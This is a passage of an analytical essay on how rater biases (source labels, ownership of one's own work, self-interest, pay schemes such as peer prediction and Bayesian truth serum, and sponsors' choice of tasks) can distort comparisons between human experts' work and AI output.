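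Familiarity with AI seems to predict the penalty better than expertise in the task does. The penalty was close to zero among reviewers who had adopted AI and among Microsoft's engineers, nearly all of whom used it. But people choose whether to adopt AI, and those who do may have had a higher opinion of it from the start. No experiment here gave some professionals a year of practice with AI and compared them with others who had none. The engineers also judged code, which they could check more objectively than most writing.

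Hiring experts therefore doesn't guarantee that a labelled comparison will be free of a label effect. Lawyers who use AI every day might show no effect even if equally experienced lawyers who avoid it show a large one. Recording how much each rater uses AI would help, but Harasta and colleagues didn't do this.

### When professionals guess who wrote it

Raters who see no label can still form a belief about the author. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) gave 43 Swedish mental health clinicians letters to a newspaper's advice column, each with the newspaper expert's published answer and one from a chatbot built on GPT-4. The researchers had removed bullet points and similar signs of AI writing. The clinicians rated 104 pairs of answers and guessed who wrote each answer.

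The clinicians guessed the source correctly 45% of the time, which is not distinguishable from chance. When the ratings were grouped by true source, the AI's answers scored 3.45 out of 5 for emotional empathy, against 3.05 for the experts', and the clinicians preferred the AI's answers overall. The AI's answers also scored higher for scientific quality, but that difference was not statistically significant.

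Sorting the same ratings by perceived authorship gives a very different picture. Answers that clinicians attributed to an expert scored 3.75 for scientific quality, and those they attributed to an AI scored 2.93. For emotional empathy, the scores were 4.12 and 2.42. The clinicians preferred the answer they believed to be an expert's in 93.55% of cases. (That figure can't be a share of either the 43 clinicians or the 104 pairs, so it presumably leaves out some pairs, such as those in which a clinician credited both answers to the same source.)

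These results are consistent because the clinicians often mistook the AI's answer for the expert's. Suppose they misidentified the sources in 55% of pairs and always chose one of the two answers. If they picked the answer they thought was the expert's 93.55% of the time, whether or not they were right about its source, the AI would win about 54% of the pairs.

The sample was small because the researchers included fewer than the 64 clinicians they had planned for. One columnist wrote four of the six expert answers, so the AI's lead may partly reflect that columnist's style.

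The 93.55% may not reflect prejudice against AI, although the paper interprets it as a bias towards experts. The researchers didn't assign the clinicians' beliefs about authorship at random, as they would have with labels. A clinician who believes that an expert wrote an answer may like it more for that reason. Or she may like the answer, assume that a chatbot couldn't have written anything so good, and conclude that an expert wrote it. The second process would also produce a strong link between preference and perceived authorship, even if the belief had no effect on the rating.

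### Liking a work and crediting it to a person

The largest dataset on this question concerns art. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses data from a public test that the blog Astral Codex Ten ran in autumn 2024. Participants looked at 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, said whether a human or an AI had made each one, and then named their favourite. The median participant classified 60% of the pictures correctly.

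Of the 9,152 people who had judged their own favourite, 76.6% believed it was human-made, compared with 54.6% of other people judging the same pictures. After adjusting for how human each picture looked to everyone and how often each person answered "human", the researchers found that people were 22.1 percentage points more likely to answer "human" for their favourite. The association was about as strong for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) as for human-made ones (22.4 points), so it can't simply reflect people recognising good human art. It also held among people who had seen none of the pictures before.

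Self-described experts in human art were more accurate than people with no knowledge of it (67% against 59%). Yet the association was 22.8 points among the experts, no weaker than in the full sample. It was only 7.4 points among people who called AI art their job or greatest passion, although that group had only 63 people. This again suggests that knowing what AI can produce matters more than knowing the field.

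The art test fits the idea that people take their enjoyment of a work as a sign that a human made it, but doesn't prove that idea. Participants named a favourite after making all their guesses, so some may have chosen it from the pictures they already believed were human-made. The association was also stronger among people who disliked AI art most (24.8 points) than among those who liked it most (16.6 points), as expected if beliefs about who made a picture affect enjoyment. Chen and colleagues therefore describe their result as an association.

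There is more direct evidence that some people do judge who made a work by how good it is. When asked for their main strategy, 1,209 participants in the art test said they had judged good or creative art to be human. Another 477 said they took technical skill as a sign of AI, so people don't always take quality as a sign of a human author.

Chen and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 230 participants read five poems by well-known poets and five by ChatGPT 3.5, and rated each poem before saying who had written it. Each extra point for quality, on a seven-point scale, went with an 11.5-percentage-point rise in the chance that the reader called the poem human. But readers may still have guessed who wrote a poem before they rated it, because the consent form had mentioned authorship.

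Other participants in the same experiment were told who had supposedly written the poems. Those who saw a poet's name rated the poems 0.81 points higher than those who read that an AI program had written them. The researchers assigned these labels at random, so beliefs about authorship can change ratings. Readers without labels rated the poems they believed were human-written 0.89 points higher than those they believed were AI-written. The two gaps are similar enough that belief alone could account for the second, although a famous name probably raises ratings more than the word "human" would.

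Belief is less likely to fully explain the clinicians' ratings. Their gap of 1.7 points for empathy is about three times as large as the label effects that Harasta and colleagues found on a scale of the same length. Label effects may differ between clinicians and lawyers, and between ratings of empathy and correctness, but belief would need an unusually strong effect to produce this gap if the quality of the answers played no part.

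For a win rate, it matters a great deal whether raters' guesses about authorship affect their choices or their choices affect their guesses. Suppose raters compare 100 unlabelled pairs of lease memos, and would prefer the model's memo in 70 of them on quality alone. If they guess the author at random and always choose the memo they attribute to a lawyer, the model will win only about 50. If they choose on quality and then attribute the better memo to a lawyer, the model will win 70. Raters prefer the memo they attribute to a lawyer every time in both cases, so that statistic can't be used to tell a badly distorted comparison from an accurate one.

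When the AI's work is better, guesses that are right less than half the time are a sign that raters are inferring authorship from quality. Raters who guess at random will be right about half the time, but raters who credit every winning memo to a lawyer will be right in only 30 of the 100 pairs, because they will mistake the model's 70 winners for human work. The poetry readers rated ChatGPT's poems higher than the poets' and identified the source correctly only 47.3% of the time. The clinicians were also right less than half the time, at 45%, but there were so few of them that this could easily be chance.

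## Do raters favour their own work and the work of their peers?

These raters judged other people's work, and most of them had little to lose. But people who compare human and AI work sometimes have a personal stake in the result. The lawyer who wrote the lease memo may have to rate it against the model's. Another lawyer at the firm may rate it, with no attachment to the memo but perhaps some loyalty to the profession. Raters may also have to compare critiques of their own work, as when a colleague and a model each critique the lawyer's memo and she has to say which critique is better. A bias in one of these situations needn't appear in the others.

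### Boxes, origami and Lego

The best-known experiments on the ownership effect used physical objects rather than writing. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012), in *The IKEA Effect*, recruited 52 people at an American university and had some of them assemble a plain black IKEA storage box while the others inspected a finished one. Everyone then bid for the box. The researchers drew a price at random and sold the box at that price to anyone who had bid at least that much, so nobody could gain by bidding more or less than the box was worth to them. Builders bid an average of 78 cents, 63% more than the inspectors' average of 48 cents. The boxes were identical, so the builders weren't bidding more for a better product or for one that suited their taste.

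A second experiment, with 106 people, came closer to comparing professional and amateur work. Participants who had folded a paper frog or crane bid an average of 23 cents for it. People who hadn't made the origami bid 5 cents for the same pieces, and 27 cents for pieces by experienced folders. The makers valued their own clumsy work about as highly as outsiders valued the experts' work.

Students who made a crane apparently thought that anyone could see its worth. The researchers asked 14 other students to guess what the average student would pay for the crane they had made, and they guessed 21 cents, slightly more than the 19 cents they bid themselves. So a wish to keep what they had made probably doesn't fully explain the students' bids. A lawyer with the same bias would sincerely believe that her memo is better, and asking her to be honest would not correct the bias.

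In a third experiment, people who had built a small Lego set bid about twice as much for it as for their partner's set. The difference was not statistically significant among people who received a ready-made set, or among those who built a set and then took it apart. Norton and colleagues conclude that effort raises the value of a thing only when it ends in a finished product. Professional comparisons usually involve finished work.

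*The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) again found that people would pay more for products they had assembled, and traced the effect to psychological ownership, the feeling that something is yours. But that feeling doesn't always raise valuations. *MyPortfolio* (Brunner, Gamm and Mill, 2022) found that people who built their own investment portfolio grew more attached to it but didn't value it more highly or trade it differently. Perhaps this is because investors can judge a portfolio by its likely returns, while there is no comparable way to judge the worth of a paper crane. If so, a lawyer should be less biased about whether her memo gets the notice deadline right than about whether it reads well.

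The feeling of ownership also depends on how much of the work a person did. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024), people who wrote without AI averaged 6.19 for ownership, while the groups that wrote with AI averaged between 4.54 and 4.70, even when they had to write prompts of at least 150 words. Lawyers who drafted the human baseline with a chatbot's help might therefore defend it less strongly. However, these scores don't measure how good people thought the text was.

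### Authors and their own papers

*How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference. A few days after the deadline, the survey asked each author to estimate the chance that the conference would accept their paper, and told them that it had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years. The median estimate was 70%, but the conference accepted only 25.8% of submissions.

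Authors' estimates of their papers' chances of acceptance matched the real acceptance rate quite well up to 35%. Above that, higher estimates did not correspond to a higher chance of acceptance, and more than 5% of all estimates were 100%. Seniority did little to prevent these errors. Authors senior enough to oversee other reviewers scored 0.33 on a measure of error where guessing 25% for every paper would score about 0.19.

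The survey received 9,907 estimates, about 27% of the possible number. The respondents' papers were not unusually good, since the conference later accepted 27% of them, but authors with high hopes may have been more willing to answer. Some may also have exaggerated their estimates in case reviewers saw them, although Rastogi and colleagues promised that reviewers wouldn't.

A more basic difficulty is that predicting acceptance is not the same as rating quality, a distinction made in the survey question. An author may judge her paper's quality accurately and still overestimate its chance of acceptance. The same conference sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of those papers. Rastogi and colleagues also cite a more direct comparison from an engineering education conference, based on only 60 responses, in which 75% of authors rated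 their own paper above the reviewers' average.

The NeurIPS authors did better at ranking their own papers against each other. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author's ranking contradicted the decision 34% of the time. Co-authors disagreed with each other about their joint papers almost as often, 32% of the time. An author who overrates all her papers equally can still rank them well, because each gets the same boost. But the same bias distorts a comparison between her memo and a model's, because she overrates only her own.

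### Why hiding the author may not help

The cleanest test of the ownership effect would show people their own work while making them believe it was someone else's. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) did this with short arguments in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. They had 237 people solve five logic problems online and explain each answer. The participants then saw the problems again, each with an answer and explanation attributed to another participant. For one problem, the researchers presented each participant's own answer and explanation as the other person's, and told the participant that they had originally given a different answer.

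Among participants who didn't notice the switch, 56% rejected their own argument. In a second experiment with 174 people, the figure was 58%. Participants rejected their bad arguments more often than their good ones, with rates in the first experiment of 66% for arguments supporting wrong answers and 41% for those supporting right answers. The false attribution made them harsher, but it also seems to have helped them see real faults.

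The switch took away participants' own answer and also gave them another, so some may have rejected the argument out of loyalty to the answer they now thought was theirs. That would still be a kind of ownership effect, but this possibility makes 56% a poor guide to what would happen if a rater merely forgot who had written a memo.

When the researchers described the trick afterwards, 53% of participants in the first experiment said they had noticed it. That figure is probably too high, since only 32% of those who said so could identify the altered problem. Still, these were brief explanations from a few minutes earlier, and the researchers had misled people about who wrote them. A lawyer who has spent a day on a memo has far more to recognise, including the order of the argument and the cases she decided to leave out. In Zindulka and colleagues' experiment, people almost always remembered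 working on sentences they had written alone a week earlier.

Recognising one's own work causes an additional problem in a pairwise comparison. If the lawyer knows that one memo is hers and the other is a model's, recognising hers identifies the model's too, just as a label would. A long delay or a common format might make recognition harder. But rewriting her memo until she no longer recognised it would probably change its quality too, and the comparison would no longer be about her work.

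### When the work is a verdict on the rater

Peer review offers a good test of how people rate work that affects them. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) asked people at NeurIPS 2022 to rate the quality of the reviews of submitted papers. The 7,740 raters included the papers' authors and reviewers, the senior researchers who oversee reviewing, and outsiders with relevant expertise. They gave 24,638 ratings on a seven-point scale.

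Authors gave higher ratings to reviews that recommended acceptance. Favourable reviews might simply be better, so the researchers looked for pairs in which the same author had rated one favourable and one unfavourable review of the same paper. They kept only pairs in which the two reviews were similar in length and had average ratings from non-authors within one point of each other. In the remaining 418 pairs, authors rated the favourable review 1.41 points higher on average, and they rated it higher 82% of the time, counting each tie as half. The other groups' ratings were not strongly related to a review's recommendation.

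Because of the one-point limit, differences in non-authors' quality ratings can't explain the whole 1.41 points, even if non-authors had rated every favourable review a full point higher. Authors may have better information, though, because they know the paper best and can tell when a critic has misread it. They did rate unfavourable reviews 1.12 points lower for understanding on a five-point scale. But authors are also badly placed to notice when a favourable reviewer has missed a flaw.

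These authors had nothing to gain from their ratings, which affected neither the reviewers nor the decisions on papers. Having their own papers reviewed was apparently enough to bias them. Hiding the reviewer's identity can't remove this bias, because the rater reacts to what the review recommends. If a model and a colleague each criticise a lawyer's memo, she may prefer the kinder critique whether or not she knows who wrote it.

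Goldberg and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment on whether raters prefer longer reviews, a bias that can easily be mistaken for self-interest. They padded ten reviews by repeating the summary, copying in the paper's abstract and adding other filler, which raised the average length from 268 to 755 words without adding substance. They then showed either the original or the padded version to 458 reviewers and senior researchers who had not handled the paper. The padded reviews scored 4.29 out of 7 and the originals 3.73. The largest effect was on ratings of whether a review covered everything it should, which rose by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. If a model writes more than people do, this preference for length will look like a preference for AI.

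### Human and AI reviews at AAAI-26

In late 2025, the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence tested AI reviews on 22,977 papers. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that each paper received one review from a system built on GPT-5 and at least two human reviews. The AI review was clearly labelled and gave no score or recommendation. Authors and committee members could then fill in a questionnaire about any review of a paper they were involved with, and the survey received 5,834 responses.

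Respondents rated the reviews on each criterion using a five-point scale. AI reviews did better on six of the nine criteria, leading by 0.67 points for identifying technical errors, 0.61 for raising points the respondent hadn't considered and 0.48 for thoroughness. Respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues, make technical errors and offer wrong or unhelpful suggestions. The differences were consistently larger among authors than among committee members.

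Committee members write the human reviews or oversee the people who do, so a desire to protect their own work or their colleagues' could explain their weaker preference for AI reviews. The survey is only weak evidence for this, because several other explanations fit equally well.

Authors had their own reason to prefer the AI reviews. The score in a human review could keep their paper out of the conference, while an AI review could criticise a paper at length without recommending rejection. Given how strongly the NeurIPS authors marked down unfavourable reviews, some of the AAAI authors were probably marking down human reviews for the same reason. That alone could produce the gap between the two groups, even if the committee showed no favouritism. But it can't easily explain the whole preference, because authors whose papers were accepted also found the AI reviews more thorough.

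Authors and reviewers are often the same people. At NeurIPS 2021, about 43% of the eligible pairs of authors and papers involved someone the conference had invited to review or to oversee reviewing. If AAAI was similar, many of the authors who preferred AI reviews were themselves reviewers. Loyalty to their fellow reviewers would have inclined them to favour the human reviews.

The groups also needed different things from a review, since authors want to know how to improve a paper and committee members have to decide whether to accept it. In written comments, the most frequent praise was for turning criticism into usable advice on revision, and the most frequent complaint was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and significance. The groups could therefore have disagreed even if each rated the reviews fairly by its own needs.

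The results also depend on who chose to answer. The survey received only 2,009 ratings of AI reviews, fewer than one for every eleven reviews the system wrote. Ordinary reviewers submitted 1,305 questionnaires about AI reviews and 879 about human ones, although the conference had at least twice as many human reviews. Some of them evidently responded to give their opinion of the AI. Authors and committee members were also free to rate different reviews, so part of the gap between their ratings may come from differences in the reviews they rated.

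The overall figures can also mislead, because authors supplied 29% of the ratings of AI reviews but 65% of the ratings of human reviews. Suppose authors give every review 0 on the survey's scale, which runs from −2 to 2, and committee members give every review 0.5. Neither group prefers AI reviews, yet the pooled average would be about 0.36 for AI reviews and 0.17 for human ones, so AI would appear to lead by almost 0.2 points. This doesn't affect the contrast between authors and committee members, because Biswas and colleagues also calculated the difference between AI and human reviews within each group.

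The AI's reviews may also have been rated higher because they were longer. Respondents complained about their length, but the padding experiment shows that people can reward extra words that add nothing. The AI's lead of 0.48 points for thoroughness is smaller than the 0.83 points that padding added to ratings of coverage. Its lead on technical errors is harder to explain by length, since padding raised ratings of how well a review supported its claims by only 0.31 points.

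### Do professionals side with their profession?

Scientists who judge reviews for a study have less at stake than the people at AAAI. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, recruited 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of those by the human reviewer they rated highest for each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did not differ significantly from that reviewer. All three models made more incorrect criticisms than the highest-rated human, which is consistent with the complaints at AAAI.

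When the scientists compared whole reviews, they rated GPT-5.2's at least as good as the top-rated human's in 48.6% of judgements. They must have known which reviews came from AI, because the question asked them to compare the AI reviewers with the human ones. A figure this high makes strong loyalty to fellow scientists unlikely, though mild loyalty could have lowered it. The models were also limited to five criticisms per paper, which may have raised their average by making them keep only their strongest points.

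Swapped-label experiments come closer to isolating loyalty to a profession. To a lawyer, a label that calls a legal document human-crafted suggests that a fellow lawyer wrote it, so the label effect includes any favour she shows her peers. If that favour were strong, lawyers should show a larger label effect than law students, but the lawyers Harasta and colleagues tested did not.

Some professionals feel threatened when they learn the source. Chakrabarty and Dhillon told trained writers that passages they had preferred in blinded comparisons came from an AI. Some writers began to question their criteria for good writing, and others their own expertise. Many saw a threat to their livelihoods. A writer who learns the source before judging could change the standard, for instance by giving more weight to the human experience behind a text. But these writers learned the source only after judging,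 so their reactions don't show how much a label would have changed their judgments.

### No direct test of experts against AI

No published study appears to have had experts rate their own work against an AI's both with and without blinding. The claim that experts overrate their own work in such comparisons rests on separate findings: people overvalue things they have made, authors are too optimistic about their papers, and source labels can change professionals' ratings. Each finding makes the claim more plausible, but none measures how large the effect is when a lawyer compares her memo with a model's.

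The closest study, by Ben Shitrit and colleagues, compared blinded and unblinded ratings, but none of its five doctors rated an answer they had written.

The gap in the evidence exists partly because careful studies don't let people rate work they were involved in. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* kept clinicians from rating summaries of notes they had worked on, and Chakrabarty and colleagues took the same precaution with their writers. This protects the studies' results from the ownership effect but leaves the effect unmeasured. Informal comparisons lack this safeguard, as when a lawyer gives a model a task she has already done and tells her colleagues that its version is worse.

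A direct test wouldn't be difficult to run. Several lawyers could each write a memo on the same lease and, some weeks later, compare the model's memo with their own and with a colleague's, sometimes with source labels and sometimes without. In a hypothetical result, lawyers rate the model's memo 1 point higher than a colleague's without labels and 0.6 points higher with them, so the labels reduce the model's lead by 0.4 points. If the lawyers rate the model's memo 0.5 points lower than their own labelled memos, the ownership effect is a further 1.1 points, provided that their stake is the same in both comparisons and each memo is also rated by a colleague. If removing the labels from their own memos doesn't change that gap, the lawyers have probably recognised their work.

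## How do pay and professional stakes affect ratings?

The lawyers' verdicts in such a test could depend on how they are paid and how they think the result will affect their jobs. The table lists the main stakes, which way each is likely to push a verdict, and the state of the evidence.

| Stake | Likely push | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | No push towards either side | Conjecture |
| Pay per comparison | Towards haste, which adds noise and may make raters rely on labels or length | Conjecture |
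| Bonus for agreeing with other raters | Towards the verdict the rater expects from the others | Simple arithmetic, but conjecture for comparisons with AI |
| Prize for which the rater also competes | Against rivals' work | Measured in a drawing game |
| Future contracts | Towards the client's hopes, or against AI if its faults keep raters employed | Related behaviour measured among film and game critics, conjecture for AI |
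| Standing of the profession | Against AI | Weak correlations |
| Job security | Against AI if it may replace the rater, for AI if the employer rewards its use | Measured for managers' plans, conjecture for ratings |

### Rivals for the same prize

The clearest measurement comes from a game that did not involve AI. In *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016), people drew pictures on a computer, submitted them to one of several exhibitions and reviewed each other's work. In one version, each accepted picture earned its creator a fixed sum. In the competitive version, the creators of accepted pictures split the reward, so one person's success cost the others money.

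*Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, written by one of the researchers for The Conversation, describes a game in which 144 players scored three pictures a round from 0 to 10. Some deliberately marked down pictures competing with their own. Reviewers also agreed with each other less under competition. The rejection rate rose by 20%, according to RealKM's *Brain power* (2016). To check the reviews, the researchers collected 23,627 ratings from people outside the game. These showed that the stricter selection hadn't raised the average quality of the exhibitions, because the reviewers had rejected more good pictures too.

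The reviewers didn't know whose pictures they were scoring, but this didn't protect the artists from self-interested scoring, because a reviewer only needed to know that a picture was competing with hers. Similarly, a lawyer who recognises the AI's memo can still score it out of self-interest when the names are removed.

Some rating formats are easier to cheat than others. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020), in *Catch Me if I Can*, point out that a selfish player in the drawing game does best by giving every picture the lowest score. Ranking is harder to exploit, because the best order depends on where the rater's own work stands. The researchers asked 55 students to rank competitors in a way that improved their own position. In the first round, about half of the students whose strategy was clear reversed the true order, which gained them nothing on average. By the fourth round, 96% were putting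 their closest rivals last. The students were told to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would do so unprompted. Raters comparing a human work with an AI work need no such practice, since the self-serving vote is obvious to anyone who knows which work is which.

The drawing game probably overstates the temptation to lie in a large study, though. A low score in the game could earn the reviewer money in the same round, but a lawyer's verdict in a large study may be one of thousands. Suppose she would lose $200,000 if AI replaced her, and her verdict raises the chance of that by one in ten million. Lying is worth two cents to her. In a trial at her own firm, where three lawyers' verdicts decide whether the firm buys the model, lying could be worth far more. Wishful thinking doesn't depend on this calculation and could affect her verdict in either setting.

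### Threats to jobs and identity

Many potential raters believe their jobs are at risk. In the survey behind *What is Work For?* (2026), 40% of white-collar workers thought it at least somewhat likely that AI or automation would replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers.

For *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (2025), Merritt, Dominski and colleagues showed about 2,000 American and British managers one of three two-minute videos in November 2025. The videos were about AI replacing workers, AI raising productivity, or AI companies in general. The job-loss video lowered managers' intentions to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations compared with the general video. Around two-thirds of those who watched it scored below the average of those who watched the general video. The productivity video had no significant average effect.

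Roughly half of the drop was associated with a lower opinion of AI's benefits, and the other half with greater concern about its risks. Evidence that AI can replace workers suggests, if anything, that it works well, so the lower opinion of its benefits is surprising. A rater who feels threatened might similarly undervalue a memo written by AI. But the managers didn't judge any AI work. They also became less willing to hire people, so the video may have made them cautious in general, not just protective of human jobs.

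An older experiment shows how pay can distort what workers tell their employers about a new tool. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, gave football makers in Pakistan a cutting die that wasted less material. Few firms used it. The die slowed the cutters down, and most firms paid them by the piece, so some cutters misled the owners about its value. At some of the firms, the researchers then offered one cutter and one printer about a month's earnings for showing the owner that they could use the die. Among firms that hadn't yet adopted it, 5 of the 13 offered the bonus did so within six months, compared with none of the 13 that weren't. The numbers are small, and the researchers measured adoption, not honesty. Still, the bonus rewarded a demonstration that the owner could check, which is safer than rewarding a favourable opinion.

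Some office workers admit to similar behaviour with AI. *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) reports a survey by the AI company Writer and the research firm Workplace Intelligence in which 29% of employees said they had sabotaged their employer's AI strategy. Some said they had tampered with performance reviews to make AI look less effective. Of those who admitted sabotage, 30% gave fear of losing their job as a reason, or about 9% of all employees surveyed.

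There is less evidence that threats to a profession's status lower ratings. *Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals’ Adoption* found that a measure of threatened professional identity helped predict whether British psychology staff intended to use generative AI, but it raised the explained variation only from 78.3% to 78.7%. *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation* (Malecki and colleagues, 2025) found that people who liked art labelled as AI work more also saw AI as less of a threat. Feeling threatened may make people like the art less, or liking the art may make AI seem less threatening.

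*Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a review of research on AI music, describes two experiments in which listeners heard the same music with different source labels. The AI label lowered appreciation more among listeners who considered creativity uniquely human. It was also associated with less activity in the branch of the nervous system that calms the body, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of threat. These listeners may have felt that AI threatened their idea of humanity rather than their jobs. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, participants rated art lower when it was labelled as AI work, regardless of their education or profession, so the label can lower ratings even when the rater's job isn't at stake.

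No published experiment appears to have made professionals fear for their jobs and then had them rate AI work against human work. It's reasonable to suspect that this fear lowers their ratings of AI work, but the size of any effect is unknown.

### Reasons to favour the AI

Worry about their jobs can also lead people to judge AI more favourably. In the Writer survey, 60% of executives said they were considering cutting employees who refused to adopt AI, and 77% said they wouldn't consider promoting people who didn't become proficient with it, according to Angelo. An employee reporting on an AI trial at such a company has a good reason to call it a success. Tech Policy Press' *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success* draws on interviews with managers in this position. The interviews show that the pressure exists, but they don't measure how often it changes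 what managers report.

Raters who work for AI developers have mixed incentives. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) analysed data on more than 1,000 professionals at micro1, a company that recruits experts to train and evaluate AI. These professionals earned about 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. A lawyer who evaluates a model may want to please the developer that pays for her work, but she also benefits if the model keeps making mistakes, because developers would stop paying for evaluations they no longer needed.

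Commercial relationships can affect professional critics' reviews without anyone writing a false one. *Strategic behavior by market intermediaries* found that media outlets took longer to publish negative reviews of heavily marketed films and video games. Critics also moved their scores away from those of close competitors. The later of two critics tended to give a lower score, according to Maryland Today's *Why Critics Don’t Pan Blockbusters*. Raters who can see each other's verdicts might therefore disagree to stand out, or agree to avoid looking foolish.

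### Paying for accuracy and agreement

If the answer to a question can be checked later, the organiser can pay raters for being right. Under a payment formula called a proper scoring rule, people maximise their expected pay by reporting what they really believe (*The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, 2021).

Even when paid for accurate ratings, raters may hold AI use against people. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers ranked 20 others and earned more if their rankings matched how many questions those people later answered correctly. Each profile showed the person's earlier accuracy and reliance on AI. Raters didn't look at accuracy alone, and a person whose accuracy was 10 percentage points lower could still rank higher by having relied on AI less. This may reflect reasonable inference rather than prejudice, because someone who does well with little help is probably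 more skilled.

There is no answer key for which of two legal memos is better, so an organiser may pay raters for agreeing with each other rather than for being correct. Suppose a rater earns $10 if her verdict matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. She thinks the AI's memo is better but expects 70% of her colleagues to pick the lawyer's. An honest vote has a 30% chance of a match and earns her $3 on average, while a vote for the lawyer's memo earns her $7 on average.

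If raters are paid for agreeing with their colleagues, and each expects the others to favour the lawyer's memo, they may all vote for it even if every one of them privately prefers the AI's. The AI's win rate would then be 0%, whether or not ties count, and inter-rater agreement would be perfect. The same payment would inflate the AI's score if raters expected their colleagues to favour the AI's memo.

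### Rewarding honest opinions without an answer key

Peer prediction is meant to remove this incentive by treating each verdict as evidence of what other raters think. People usually expect an opinion to be more common if they hold it themselves. Suppose a rater who prefers the AI's memo expects 30% of her colleagues to agree, while a rater who prefers the lawyer's memo expects only 10% to choose the AI's. An organiser who knows these figures can treat a vote for the AI's memo as a forecast of 30% and a vote for the lawyer's as a forecast of 10%, then pay each rater according to how accurate her forecast is.

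One way to do this is to look at a random colleague's verdict and pay the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave it. For the rater who prefers the AI's memo, an honest vote counts as a 30% forecast and has an expected score of

0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.7 × ln 0.7 = −0.61

If she votes for the lawyer's memo, the organiser assigns her a 10% forecast, and her expected score falls to −0.76. She now earns more by being honest, even though she expects most colleagues to disagree. Adding a flat fee can keep her total payment positive.

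The organiser rarely knows what raters expect, however. Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004, gets around this by asking. Each rater gives a verdict and also predicts how the others' verdicts will divide, as *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains. A rater who gives verdict k scores

ln(xₖ / yₖ) + α × Σⱼ xⱼ ln(pⱼ / xⱼ)

Here xₖ is the share of raters who gave verdict k, and yₖ is the geometric mean of the shares that raters predicted for it. The first term rewards a verdict that is more common than raters predicted. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) gives the example of an answer from 50% of people, which would do well if the average prediction was 25% and badly if it was 75%. The second term measures how far the rater's own predictions pⱼ were from the true shares, summed over all possible verdicts j. It is zero for a perfect prediction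 and negative otherwise, and α sets its weight.

Suppose 30% of raters vote for the AI's memo, and raters predict the vote shares as before. The average prediction for the AI's memo is then about 14%, so a vote for it earns ln(0.30 / 0.139), or 0.77, from the first term. The lawyer's memo gets 70% of the votes, and the average prediction for it is 83%, so a vote for it earns −0.18.

This gives a rater who prefers the lawyer's memo no reason to switch, because she expects only 10% of votes to go to the AI's. If she is right, a vote for the AI's memo would earn −0.11, and a vote for the lawyer's would earn 0.03. Under Prelec's assumptions, each rater does best by voting honestly as long as the others do too.

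*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* notes that honesty isn't the only stable outcome, since raters can also settle on dishonest strategies that pay at least as well. According to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which adapts Prelec's score to train language models, the reward for honesty also shrinks when everyone already knows how opinion divides, or when people give the same answer for different reasons. Both conditions could easily arise when lawyers compare human and AI work. They may have seen a model's published win rate, and some may reject its memo for a wrong citation while others reject it for dull prose.

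The payments may also be too small to outweigh an outside stake. In the peer prediction example, honesty is worth 0.15 points, or about $1.50 at $10 a point. That is too little to persuade a lawyer who thinks she could lose her job by voting honestly.

A bias that all the raters share is even harder to remove. Suppose that in one study two memos are equally good, but the raters see source labels and dislike AI, so 80% sincerely prefer the lawyer's. In another, the lawyer's memo is better, and 80% of unprejudiced raters prefer it. If the raters' predictions are also the same, every payment will be the same in both studies, because the truth serum formula uses only verdicts and predictions. The payments can therefore reward raters for reporting their sincere opinions, but can't be used to distinguish prejudiced opinions from unprejudiced ones.

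### The sponsor's stake

The organisation that pays for a comparison can affect the result by choosing the tasks, even if every rater is honest and doesn't know which work is the AI's. Suppose an AI model wins 60% of comparisons on lease memos and 30% on negotiation letters, with no ties. A test with equal numbers of each gives a win rate of 45%. If the model's developer makes 80% of the tasks lease memos, the win rate is 54%. If a lawyers' association makes 80% of them negotiation letters, it is 36%.

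In Esposito and Zhang's economic model of AI testing, a firm can spend effort to give more weight to the tasks that suit its product. It has more incentive to do so when a high score brings larger rewards and when the test is easier to influence. A sponsor can also choose a weak human baseline, count ties in its favour or leave an unwelcome result unpublished. Opponents of AI can use similar methods to bias a comparison against it.

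Conflicts of interest are common. OpenAI created GDPval, a benchmark that tests its own models alongside competitors', and AAAI surveyed people about AI reviews that it had introduced at its own conference. Esposito and Zhang's evidence that expert evaluators are scarce and well paid comes from a company that supplies such evaluators. These conflicts don't show that the results are wrong, and the organisation that runs a service often has the best data on it.

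Writer sells AI systems to businesses, and its survey's definition of sabotage includes entering company information into public AI tools and using tools the employer hasn't approved. Some of the people counted as saboteurs may be enthusiastic about AI but prefer another company's product. The survey could therefore give a misleading picture of resistance to AI even if every answer was accurate.

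### Payment terms and disclosures

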